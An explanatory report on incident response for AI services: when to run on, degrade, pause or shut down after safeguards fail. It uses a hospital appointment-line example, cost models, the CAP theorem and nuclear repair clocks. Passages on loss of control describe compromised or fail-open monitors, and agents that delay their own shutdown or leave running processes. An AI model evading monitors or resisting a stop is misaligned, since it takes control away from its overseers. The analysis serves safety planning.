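# Continuity and integrity when AI services are degraded, paused or shut down during incidents

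## What is being traded, and what the choices are

An AI service can keep running after losing some of its safeguards, for example when a filter crashes, the people on duty cannot keep up with the alerts, or an intruder gets a password. The operator then has to decide whether to keep the service running, cut it back, pause it or shut it down. Emergency stops are common in other fields, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed incident response framework for AI developers, cites nuclear energy, finance and lifts as examples. But stopping a service that people rely on also causes harm.

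In this invented example, a hospital runs an AI service on its appointment line. Patients call or type at any hour to book, move or cancel appointments and to ask how to prepare for them, such as when to stop eating before an operation or whether to take their morning tablets. The service passes anyone who describes urgent symptoms to a nurse. A second program, the output monitor, checks each reply before it goes out and holds back those that give wrong medical instructions or disclose another patient's details. At two in the morning the monitor stops working, but the language model still answers within a second. One engineer is on call, and the clerks arrive at seven.

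Continuity means that the service stays available to the people who depend on it. Integrity means that its outputs and actions are what they should be, uncorrupted and properly checked. Most of the model's replies are probably as good at 2:05 as they were at 1:55, but nothing now catches a bad one, and a patient who is told that breakfast is fine before a general anaesthetic may come to harm. The engineer can prevent this by stopping the line, but then a patient who rings about bleeding after surgery gets no answer.

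The engineer has four options:

- **Run on.** The service stays as it is while someone repairs the monitor.
- **Degraded mode.** The service continues with fewer functions, users, requests or permissions, or with a weaker model. The line might go on moving appointments while every question about preparation goes to a recorded message. The idea is an old one in engineering: a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *fail soft*, defines it as the selective termination of non-essential functions after a failure.
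- **Pause.** The operator withdraws the service, or one use of it, for a time and intends to restore it.
- **Shutdown.** The operator stops the service completely, with no set plan to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this is likelier than a targeted restriction to break the applications that customers have built on a model, and that in some industries the result could be loss of life.

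Every option except continuing as normal needs a fallback, such as an older model, another provider, or people, to do the work while the normal service is unavailable. The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped or reduced system causes no further harm. If the hospital has told surgical patients to ring the line, letting it go silent is not a safe state, but diverting calls to a nurse may be. The hospital can set an impact tolerance beforehand, which is the greatest disruption it is prepared to bear, perhaps four hours at night but only twenty minutes after eight in the morning. It can also write down a restart condition, which is what someone must show before the line returns to normal, for instance that the monitor has caught a set of planted bad replies.

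The best option depends on how much harm a bad reply or a missed call would do, how likely each is, and what the engineer can switch off.

### The parts of an AI service

Besides the model, the service includes classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as permitted and harmful. In Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classifiers check both the prompt (what the user sends) and the completion (what the model returns), and Microsoft monitors for abuse separately. The table applies the same division to the hospital.

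| Part | Its work on the appointment line | What keeps running if only this part stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the replies | The telephone connection, the booking system and the logs; patients get the fallback, if there is one |
| Classifier in front of the model | Screens messages for abuse and attempts at manipulation | The model, which now receives everything; the output monitor still checks its replies |
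| Classifier behind the model (the output monitor) | Checks replies before they go out | The model and its tools; replies reach patients unchecked |
| Tools and network access | Let the model read the calendar and change bookings | Conversation; the model can give advice, good or bad, but cannot alter a booking |
| User accounts | Determine who may use the service | The service, for everyone whose account remains open |
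| Logging | Records messages, replies and bookings | Everything else, but nobody can later establish what patients were told |
| Staff who watch the service | Read alerts, investigate, order a stop | All the machinery, including its alarms, with nobody to answer them |

Stopping the model, the tools or the accounts reduces what the service can do. If the hospital loses a classifier, the logs or the staff instead, the service can do as much as before and patients notice no change, but the hospital is less able to prevent problems or find out about them.

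An operator can also restrict a service in narrower ways than the table shows. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on particular users, on the number of requests, on features such as the length of text a model can take in, and on uses such as high-stakes applications or calling outside tools. For the hospital, a cap on requests is attractive at two in the morning, when calls are few enough for a nurse to read each reply before it goes out, but by half past eight there are too many calls for a nurse to do this.

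Another of their measures is an allowlist of approved customers who keep access when everyone else loses it. This protects emergency services and similar users from a general stop, but it is safe only if the approved customers still control their accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer rejects an allowlist because the attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue from there.

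Faults can also be confined to one part of a service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes worse results in its coding tool Claude Code and two related products to three changes. The changes did not affect the programming interface through which other companies use Anthropic's Claude models. Withdrawing the models from those companies would have cut off their service without fixing the faults.

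### Four ways a safeguard is compromised

A safeguard is any person, procedure or system that keeps the service safe, such as the engineer or the output monitor. A safeguard is compromised when it is missing, broken, overloaded, deceived or under the influence of someone who should not control it. The cause matters because it greatly affects how much the operator knows.

**The system is down.** This is the hospital's case, and it is the easiest to handle if an alarm sounds, because the engineer then knows which check has stopped and when it stopped.

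**The system is working but wrong.** This kind of failure triggers no alert. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 open-source agent systems, programs in which a language model chooses some of the actions. One, the research-writing system STORM, prompts a model to answer "Yes." or "No." on whether a user's topic is appropriate. The code then checks only whether the answer begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer approves the topic. Across 496 places where the 40 systems call a model, 82% had checks in code both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement set for them in the study. The 5.3% partly reflects a strict standard, which AI agents drew up and human reviewers checked. Still, an operator who only counts the checks in place learns little about whether they would catch errors.

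**Staff are absent or overloaded.** A large service produces more logs than people can read. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to face data overload even with automated tools to sort the alerts, because calibrating those tools still takes human judgment. Falling back on staff when the AI is down has the same weakness. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a framework paper on AI in regulated firms, that human oversight counts as a control only if the people are there, can still do the work without the AI, and practise it. If the hospital gave up its night clerks when it bought the AI line, it can't rely on clerks to take over at night.

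**Staff or their credentials are under hostile influence.** An intruder with the engineer's password can switch the monitor off and record the outage as maintenance. Someone who bribes, threatens or deceives the engineer can get the same result without breaking into anything. When a monitor crashes or a team is exhausted, the hospital can assume that whoever orders the stop is trying to protect patients, but here it cannot. An attacker who needs the line open may give the instruction to keep running, and one who wants to take down the hospital's telephones may give the instruction to stop. The attacker may also have sent the message that the monitor is repaired, and may have access to the logs the hospital would use to check.

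The classic defence is to require two people. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces pages of that paper for a university course. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

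The hard part for the hospital is deciding which actions should need a second person's approval. If stopping the line takes two people, one absent or corrupted colleague can keep it running, but if it takes only one, a single stolen password can shut it down. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote their two-key principle for granting access, not for withdrawing a service. Applied here, it suggests requiring two people to run the line without the monitor or return it to normal, and only one to stop it. This would cause some false stops, which the hospital can tolerate only if its fallback works.

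### Fail open and fail closed

A service's builders decide in advance what it does when a safeguard breaks and no engineer has responded yet. It can fail open, letting requests through without the safeguard, or fail closed, refusing requests until the safeguard works again. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, treats this as a choice between availability and security, and fails closed by default.

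Builders fail open because they want to keep a product functioning and so hold down administration and support costs, according to *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry adds that this leaves administrators with a false sense of security. Microsoft documents a fail-open default in which a request still completes, unfiltered, if the content filter is down or too slow. The response carries HTTP 200, the ordinary code for success, with an error message further inside. Customers can make their application fail closed by having it look for that message and withhold the reply. If they check only the code, they will not know that the filter was off.

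The argument for failing closed also rests mainly on detection. In the pages that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder observe that a mechanism that fails by refusing is quickly found out because legitimate users complain, while one that fails by allowing may go unnoticed in normal use. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional check that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. Weng and colleagues found that this check failed open, returning "allow" when the model's answer was empty or unreadable, or when the request failed. Two later guards would have failed closed on an error, but the check had already turned every error into an "allow". Weng and colleagues found 146 instances of fail-open handling in 30 of the 40 systems, and judged 23 of those instances technically exploitable.

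Failing closed differs from failing safe, although some papers, including *Countermind*, use "fail-safe" for both. NIST's glossary definitions of *fail secure* and *fail safe* separate the two ideas. A system that fails secure keeps its secure state, but the failure may still damage something. A system that fails safe prevents damage to specified data, property and life, but the failure may still compromise security. An appointment line that refuses every call is secure, but whether it is safe depends on where a bleeding patient turns next.

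*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an experimental medical triage system that tries to do both. When its model is missing, times out or cannot classify a patient, the system returns an error telling staff to triage by hand and puts nothing in the queue. An earlier build automatically fell back on a keyword matcher. In a test on Kinyarwanda text, the matcher caught a small minority of critical cases and sent the large majority to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers withhold the exact rates because they cannot reproduce them, and no model has yet met their own standard for use, so the paper offers a design lesson, not evidence from patients. They removed the matcher because nobody triages a patient whom the system appears to have triaged already, and that reasoning is persuasive even without patient data.

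### Available and wrong

In all these cases some safeguard has failed, but a service can also lose integrity with every safeguard in place and every indicator normal. Conventional monitoring checks whether a system responds, how fast, and with how many errors. A language model that has gone wrong still responds on time and in fluent sentences. Shelby's example of a system that is "continuously available and continuously wrong" is a credit-scoring model that scores each application promptly but becomes less accurate as the lender enters a new market and its applicants gradually change.

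Failures can occur even when the model is not at fault. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) distinguish loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones, which return a success code and pass every health check. In one silent failure from their own testing, two processes served the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second erased what the first had added. On the appointment line, the lost turn might be the one in which a patient mentioned blood thinners. Pandey and Singh hold that silent failures are the most severe, but their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, and both authors work for a vendor. The catalogue is enough to establish that such failures happen, but not to estimate how often.

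Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses. It adds that the company admitted to noticing too late. Users had been complaining for weeks, and for much of that time Anthropic kept a degraded service running without having decided to. Anthropic listed the problem as an incident on its public status page, under *Model output quality* (2025), and closed it on 17 September.

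Shelby proposes that firms watch for changes in what goes into a model, test its outputs against cases with known answers, and decide in advance how much error counts as failure, so that an impact tolerance covers correctness as well as downtime. He concedes that this is much harder when a firm reaches the model through someone else's interface and the version may change without notice. A hospital that rents its model has this problem. It can ask the line the same fifty questions about fasting and tablets every hour and compare the answers, but if they change, it may not be able to find out why.

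## When stopping is the better choice: models and their limits

Suppose the hospital's output monitor is running again, but the engineer no longer trusts it. It has held back no replies for three hours, on a night when it would normally catch two or three, and the log shows a login that nobody can explain. The monitor may still be fine. Whether to keep the line open depends on how likely the monitor is to be compromised, and on how the harm of running without it compares with the harm of an outage.

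### An expected-cost model

Let p be the probability that the safeguards are compromised. The figures in this example are invented, and only their ratios matter. An outage causes a loss of 100 an hour, in any unit that can also measure harm to patients. Running normally causes harm of 10,000 an hour on average if the safeguards are compromised, and no loss or harm if they are sound. Degraded mode keeps 80% of the service's value, so it loses 20 an hour. It also lets through 5% of the harm, which is 500 an hour if the safeguards are compromised.

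The expected cost per hour is then 10,000p for continuing normal operation, 20 + 500p for degraded mode, and 100 for a pause or shutdown.

| p | Run on | Degraded mode | Stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 20.5 | 100 | Run on |
| 1% | 100 | 25 | 100 | Degraded mode |
| 10% | 1,000 | 70 | 100 | Degraded mode |
| 20% | 2,000 | 120 | 100 | Stop |
| 100% | 10,000 | 520 | 100 | Stop |

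Running on and degrading have the same expected loss when 10,000p = 20 + 500p, or p is about 0.2%. Degrading and stopping have the same expected loss when 20 + 500p = 100, or p = 16%. So the engineer should run on below about 0.2%, degrade between there and 16%, and stop above 16%. When the monitor has clearly crashed, p is 100%, and stopping has the lowest expected loss on these figures.

The engineer should therefore leave normal operation long before a compromise looks likely, because a compromise could do a hundred times as much harm as the outage. *ConfGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, assumes a similar imbalance. It puts the cost of a catastrophic failure after missed maintenance at $50,000, and that of a false alarm at $200 plus the downtime. Without counting downtime, a maintenance visit pays for itself once its chance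 of preventing such a failure exceeds 0.4%.

The costs in *ConfGuard* also suggest that a good degraded mode is possible when most of the harm comes from one function that can be switched off. The agent's other mistakes, such as ordering the wrong part or sending the wrong technician, cost roughly $100 to $2,000 and can be fixed on the next visit. *ConfGuard* therefore limits its guarantee to the urgency rating, which accounts for most of the expected loss. The appointment line may be similar if nearly all the danger lies in advice about fasting and tablets, since the hospital can switch that off and still move appointments. If the danger were spread evenly across everything the line does, dropping a fifth of the service would remove only about a fifth of the harm.

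The same algebra gives a general condition for when degraded mode is worth using. Let C be the hourly cost of an outage, H the hourly harm, k the share of value that degraded mode keeps and h the share of harm it keeps. Degrading becomes cheaper than running on at p = (1 − k)C / [(1 − h)H], and stopping becomes cheaper than degrading at p = kC / (hH). Degrading is the cheapest option between these two points, and that range exists only if k is greater than h, meaning that degraded mode keeps a larger share of the value than of the harm.

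A higher outage cost can rule out stopping. Suppose the line is patients' only way to reach help after surgery, so an outage costs 2,000 an hour. Degraded mode then costs 400 + 500p, which is at most 900, so stopping is never the cheapest option. Degrading becomes the cheapest option once p exceeds 400/9,500, or about 4%. The statistical studies discussed later include measured outage costs.

### When degraded mode relies on the same safeguard

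The 5% figure assumes that something other than the suspect monitor protects patients in degraded mode. Suppose instead that the hospital switches to a smaller model and caps the number of calls, but still relies on the same monitor to catch bad replies. In the worst case, these changes prevent no harm, and the expected loss in degraded mode is 20 + 10,000p. That is always 20 more than the loss from running normally, so the only options worth considering are running normally and stopping. Stopping is better when p is above 1%, the point where 10,000p = 100.

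An engineer who overlooks the shared monitor will degrade the service when stopping would cost less, for any p between 1% and 16%. At p = 10%, degrading appears to cost 70 an hour but actually costs 1,020, while stopping would cost 100. Even if the chance that degraded mode shares the fault is only one in two, its expected cost is 20 + 5,250p, and it is the best choice only when p is between about 0.4% and 1.5%.

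The same reasoning applies to any stack of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing. They also compare seven ways of making AI systems behave safely and tentatively conclude that many of the methods' weaknesses overlap. Most of these methods work through training, so the comparison doesn't show how often a filter and a monitor fail together in a live service, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

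Shared dependence can be hard to see because the safeguards may look like separate products. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If similar models fill all three roles, they share blind spots, so the builder can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. The paper cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models grow more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. A hospital that checks one model's medical advice with a closely related model should expect some of the same mistakes from both.

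Safeguards under the same management can also weaken together. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. One set of policies governs the developers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff may grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken all four controls. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public documents and have not observed it in a company.

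An independent check is worth having for the hospital, even a poor one. Dung and Mai make a similar point about research priorities: they would often favour a technique that fails more often but for different reasons. A tired nurse reading every reply will miss some errors, but an intruder who alters the monitor does not affect the nurse's reading. This advantage disappears if the nurse reads only the replies that the monitor flags.

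### What the calculation leaves out

*Restarting has a cost.* *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for controlling large groups of AI agents, calls for safe resumption procedures in case an interruption proves unwarranted. If a restart costs the hospital 400 in staff time and testing, stopping for a one-hour incident costs 500, and degraded mode is cheaper until p reaches 96%. For an eight-hour incident, degraded mode is cheaper only until p reaches 26%. Restart costs therefore strengthen the case for degraded mode when the doubt is likely to be resolved quickly.

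The calculation starts when the engineer becomes suspicious, but the harm may have begun earlier. If the intruder disabled the monitor at eleven and the engineer notices at two, patients have already suffered 30,000 in harm, as much as 300 hours of outage would cause. No decision at two can undo that harm, so the hospital might gain more from noticing sooner than from a better rule about stopping.

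*Some harm is irreversible.* An average of 10,000 an hour could mean many small errors that the clerks correct in the morning or one death in a great many hours, and the calculation does not distinguish between them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives reasons for making AI agents interruptible, including that their actions may be irreversible and that errors compound from one step to the next. The risk of irreversible harm favours stopping early when the service acts on the world, but stopping can also cause irreversible harm if an emergency call goes unanswered.

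*Nobody knows p.* This matters less than it seems in a single decision, because the calculation uses only the average estimate of p. If the engineer thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the average is about 15%. Estimating that average accurately is harder. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that even when safeguards are containing a dangerous system, people may not know whether or why the safeguards are working. For example, if the only report of a quiet night comes from the monitor itself, that report is weak evidence that the monitor works.

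*The decision-maker may bear only part of the harm.* Suppose that the company running the line bears the full cost of an outage through its contract, but only a tenth of the harm to patients. Running normally then costs the company 1,000p, and degrading costs it 20 + 50p. It will run normally until p reaches about 2%, ten times the threshold when everyone's losses are counted, and it will not stop at any value of p. Similarly, Carlucci and colleagues separate losses to a developer from losses to society, because a leak that is a liability for the company may do much more harm to everyone else. An operator's own losses are therefore a poor basis for deciding when to stop, unless a rule or contract makes the operator count the harm to others.

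*Waiting can produce information.* Suppose that p is 20%, the incident will last ten hours, and a one-hour test will show for certain whether the monitor is compromised. Stopping throughout costs 1,000. Stopping for the test, then staying stopped or returning to normal depending on the result, costs 100 for the first hour and an average of 20 for each of the other nine, or 280 in total. If the test works only on live calls, the engineer can degrade the service for that hour instead, at a cost of 120. The total is then 300, still far less than stopping throughout. So it can make sense to run in degraded mode above the 16% threshold, provided that somebody is using the time to find out what is wrong.

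### The CAP theorem and why it is only an analogy

Distributed computing, the study of services that run on several machines at once, has a formal result about a similar conflict. In a talk in 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions (CAP) all at once. In 2002, Gilbert and Lynch proved a precise version, known as the CAP theorem, in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*.

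Their definitions are narrow. A service is consistent if its copies of the data behave like a single copy, so that anyone who reads a value after a change is complete sees that change or a later one. It is available if every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets a response. In a partition, the network loses every message between one group of machines and another.

To prove this, suppose that the hospital keeps its bookings in two data centres, north and south, and the link between them fails. A patient moves an operation from Monday to Tuesday through the northern centre, which must confirm the change because the service guarantees everyone a response. A ward then asks the southern centre for the date. South has received the same messages as if the patient had never called, so even better software there could not detect the change. It must either answer Monday, which is wrong,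 or give no answer.

Gilbert and Lynch go further for networks with no clocks, where a machine cannot distinguish a lost message from a slow one. On such a network, a service that always responds cannot guarantee consistency even while the network is working. With timers, if messages either arrive within a known time or not at all, the southern centre can wait that long before it falls back on the old date, so it gives out old dates only during a real fault. The service can also limit how long old data persists after the link returns. During the partition itself, however, it must still choose between a possibly wrong answer and no answer.

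The engineer is in a similar position to the southern centre, since a silent monitor looks the same whether it has nothing to catch or has stopped working. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* places the result within a wider conflict between safety, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness, meaning that something good eventually happens. It also describes how designers manage this conflict by dividing a service and making a different choice for each part. An online shop can keep its shopping basket available at the risk of losing an item, while requiring its billing records to be correct. An airline can sell seats from slightly old data while the plane is nearly empty and require fresher data as it fills. Degraded mode uses the same idea, and the airline's rule suggests that a hospital could tighten its restrictions as the consequences of an error grow.

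But the theorem does not prove that an AI service must choose between continuity and integrity as this report uses the words. In the theorem, consistency means that copies agree. Two copies of a model are consistent if both tell a patient to eat breakfast before an anaesthetic, even though that advice is unsafe. The theorem also concerns lost messages, and Gilbert and Lynch note that a denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic, cannot simply be modelled as a partition. They add that malicious intrusions call for a somewhat different understanding of the trade-off. Finally, the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a service will fail or how much harm a failure will do, so it gives neither p nor the costs.

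Even database specialists overextend the CAP theorem. In *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, Kleppmann (2015) objects that people often cite it as proof that databases with looser consistency are more available, a claim that has some truth but needs more careful reasoning. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) replaces the theorem's yes-or-no properties with a numerical relation between inconsistency, unavailability and network delay. Measuring by degrees is closer to the hospital's problem, though the inconsistency measured is still disagreement between machines.

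Gilbert and Lynch also observe that a system that ignores all requests is trivially consistent because it never gives a wrong answer. Such a system fails secure, but it may not fail safe, because people who rely on it could be harmed when it doesn't respond.

### Constraints instead of probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet estimate the probability of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. There is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. If they are right, an operator of a powerful agent has no sound value of p to compare with a threshold.

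Their alternative starts from conditions that must hold. The main method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. An analyst lists the unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then turns each hazard into a constraint. Next, the analyst maps who can give which orders and what information they get back. For each order, such as "stop this agent", the analyst asks how it could cause harm if it were not given, given unnecessarily, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long, and then looks for what could cause each of these problems. This can uncover dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the parts work badly together.

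Two of the resulting constraints affect the choice between running and stopping. If a model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards can handle, the operator must upgrade the safeguards or shrink the operation to what the existing ones cover. If the hospital's monitor can still verify appointment times but can no longer check medical advice, the line should handle only appointment times. This is a better basis for degraded mode than a fixed list of minor functions, because the reduced service then depends on which safeguards still work.

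The other constraint is that people or machines must be able to detect and stop a dangerous action before it takes effect. If they cannot, the operator must slow the system or hold back its outputs until they can. According to public accounts of monitoring at AI developers, human review happens around 30 minutes after an agent finishes an interaction. At 10,000 an hour, the harm reaches 5,000 in that time, as much as fifty hours of outage would cause. A reviewer at that point can investigate but cannot prevent anything. The hospital's original arrangement meets the constraint because a working monitor checks each reply before the patient hears it, whereas having staff read a sample of calls the next morning does not.

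The analysis also covers restarting. When a model has operated beyond its safeguards and caused losses, the operator must halt it, audit everything it did in that period and repair the damage. The operator may not resume until tests have shown that the safeguards match the model's demonstrated abilities. The hospital's restart condition, a test with planted bad replies, would check the monitor, but it would take an audit of the night's calls to identify patients who heard bad advice while the monitor was down.

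Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published documents name an official who may authorise temporary use of a model before a full audit, but name nobody with the power to pause or restrict it. Companies may have assigned that power privately.

The constraints also have weaknesses. They require the operator to detect that safeguards no longer match the system. The engineer with the silent monitor cannot do this, and so must still make some judgement of probability. The list of unacceptable losses includes the developer's revenue, reputation and legal standing, but not harm to people who lose the service. That omission is reasonable for an internal coding tool but would be serious for a hospital. The evidence is also thin. Carlucci and colleagues used public sources to analyse an imaginary company. They had a language model draft about 250 scenarios, which they then checked, and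 they declined to rank the dangers because they had no data on frequency or severity.

### Does stopping lead to a safe state?

The calculation assumes that stopping the service removes all the harm it causes. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examines the idea that stopping is simple, starting with the red button beside an escalator. Pressing it is generally safe and needs no expertise, yet an unwarranted stop can injure riders. A process plant has to be shut down in sequence. Stopping an AI agent in one place may leave its activity running in another. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the law does not settle what counts as one.

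Carlucci and colleagues list several ways in which stopping an agent can fail or do damage:

- The stop command may need the agent's cooperation, so an unresponsive agent delays its own shutdown.
- Programs that the agent started may continue after it has stopped.
- Other systems may already have picked up its harmful output.
- The stop may fall between the two halves of a task. If the appointment line cancels an old booking and stops before making the new one, the patient has no appointment.
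- The agent may hold exclusive access to a shared resource, such as the hospital's calendar, and leave it locked against the clerks.

If stopping leaves even 2% of the harm in place, the total loss is 100 + 200p, and the threshold for stopping rises from 16% to about 27%. If it leaves 5%, stopping removes no more harm than degraded mode and loses more of the service, so it is never the best choice.

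Some remedies are technical. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends tracking every task an agent has passed to other agents, so that a stop reaches them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to provide graduated steps for slowing, pausing, isolating and finally terminating an agent. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. For the hospital, that means keeping a record the clerks can use to restore cancelled bookings.

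A needless stop can also make later ones less effective. Carlucci and colleagues include the possibility that a false alarm erodes trust, so that staff hesitate to order the next stop or to obey it. This qualifies the earlier suggestion that any one person should be able to stop the line. That rule works only if managers expect some false stops and do not punish the people who order them.

A service can also become impossible to stop safely because too much depends on it. Carlucci and colleagues would forbid operators from building such dependencies and, if one appears anyway, require them to restore the ability to shut down before the system continues any safety-relevant action. Taken literally, this is awkward for a hospital that has dismissed its night clerks, because the line would have to stop giving urgent help precisely because stopping it is unsafe. Under a more workable reading,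 the hospital would first bring in a nurse to take the urgent calls, then restrict the line to rescheduling appointments until it has a fallback for the rest.

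## Written rules that require a halt when a safeguard is lost

In the hospital example, one engineer has to judge in the middle of the night how likely a compromise is and how much harm an outage would do. Some industries leave much less of that judgement to the person on shift. Their rules specify in advance how long operation may continue without each safeguard, under what restrictions, and what happens when the time runs out.

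### Nuclear power: a clock for repairs

US reactors run under technical specifications, which form part of the plant's licence. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), requires these to include limiting conditions for operation, which set the lowest level of equipment performance needed to run the plant safely. When a reactor does not meet a limiting condition, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit until the condition is met again. The remedial action is in effect a degraded mode whose terms the regulator approved in advance.

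The rule also requires a limiting condition for equipment that has to work to stop or limit an accident, and for instruments that detect serious deterioration in the barrier around the reactor's coolant. A reactor may therefore have to stop because it has lost a means of detection, even if nothing else is wrong. By the same logic, a hospital could not treat its output monitor as optional.

According to a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, the limits usually require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that the system can survive any single failure. When one part breaks, the plant is still protected, but the system might not survive another failure. The specifications give the company a fixed time to get the part working again.

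Emergency diesel generators show how this works. They power the safety equipment if the grid fails. The NRC's model specifications for reactors of Westinghouse design require two generators and two separate grid connections while the reactor is running or still hot. Suppose that one generator breaks down at noon on a Monday:

1. By 1 p.m., staff check that the grid connections are live and correctly switched. They repeat this at least every eight hours.
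2. If they find that safety equipment on the other generator's side is also out of service, they have four hours to declare its counterpart on the broken generator's side out of service too. This may start a shorter clock.
3. By noon on Tuesday, they either establish that the second generator does not share the first one's fault or start it to show that it works.
4. By noon on Thursday, they repair the broken generator.
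5. If they fail, they must stop the chain reaction by 6 p.m. and bring the reactor to a cooler shutdown state by midnight.

The Tuesday check addresses the problem of shared safeguards. Three more days of operation are acceptable largely because there is a second generator, so staff have to rule out a fault common to both generators before they rely on the second one.

The company has less time to act as more protection is lost. If a grid connection and a generator both fail, it has 12 hours to restore one of them. If both generators fail, it has two hours to restore one. If three of the four sources fail, it must begin the general shutdown procedure immediately. Plants can differ from the model, and one plant's specifications, published by the NRC, allow seven days when a single generator fails.

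### Why the reactor does not stop at once

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, recommended the 72-hour limit in *Availability of Electric Power Sources* (1974). The guide explains why an immediate shutdown may be more dangerous than a short delay. A large reactor that stops suddenly can destabilise the grid, which also powers its safety equipment. If both diesel generators are broken, the plant could then be left without alternating current. The guide therefore allows two hours, during which staff try to restore a generator and grid controllers prepare for the loss of the plant, for example by raising output elsewhere.

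Under the guide, the company may use this extra time only for repairs and must schedule preventive maintenance for periods when the reactor is shut down anyway. If one more failure could cut off all grid power, the plant must reduce output to the minimum for stable operation. A single lost grid connection counts as two if the cause, such as an ice storm, could soon bring down the other. The plant may resume full operation only after staff have verified that the restored source works.

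The NRC's *Technical Specification Requirements for Plant Shutdown* quantifies the same problem. In 1982 the McGuire plant lost the high-pressure pumps that inject water into the reactor, and its specifications required a fairly rapid shutdown. NRC staff worried that shutting down might create a need for the failed pumps. A laboratory then compared shutting down with continuing to run for a different reactor type with two backup cooling systems out of action. It estimated the chance of losing the main water supply at 0.25% during a shutdown and 0.16% during one more day of running.

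| Choice | Estimated core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 3.5 |
| Run for 1 day | 2.2 |
| Run for 1.5 days | 3.2 |
| Run for 2 days | 4.3 |

On these figures, keeping the reactor running is safer than shutting it down if the repair takes less than about a day and a half. This result is fragile because the 0.25% rests on rough assumptions about how often shutdowns go wrong, and the comparison leaves out the chance that the repair fails and the reactor has to stop anyway. The NRC stressed how much the answer depended on the inputs and never calculated a general rule from it. But the exercise does show that an allowed repair time has to balance the danger of a second failure while the reactor runs against the danger created by shutting it down.

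A reactor's safety limits are bounds on variables such as pressure and temperature that protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a shutdown, with no time allowed for repairs. The company must then find the cause, record what it did to prevent a repetition, and get the NRC's authorisation before restarting. By contrast, if a generator breaks, the plant can return to normal once its own staff have restored the equipment.

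### Minimum staffing and the emergency clause

In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift. Under that rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), a plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site. One senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. Technical specifications commonly let a crew fall below the minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided managers act immediately to fill the gap.

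Even a simple staffing minimum can be broken through a misunderstanding. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes a shift supervisor and a technical adviser who left a control room by different exits, each believing the other would stay. The operators at the controls noticed and paged the adviser, who returned within three minutes. An AI company that requires one qualified person to watch its alerts would likewise need another person or a system to detect when that person has left.

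The rules also provide for emergencies they do not anticipate. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a company may depart from its licence if this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequately protective action within the licence is immediately apparent. The Code of Federal Regulations repeats this clause in its newer Part 53, which requires approval from at least a senior operator or an operator with a general licence, so the decision can be made on shift without waiting for the head office or the regulator.

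According to the NRC's account of the McGuire problem, the NRC considered defining the permitted departures in more detail when it wrote the original clause, but concluded that this was not feasible and would defeat the clause's purpose. The clause is limited to protecting the public and does not cover the cost of an outage.

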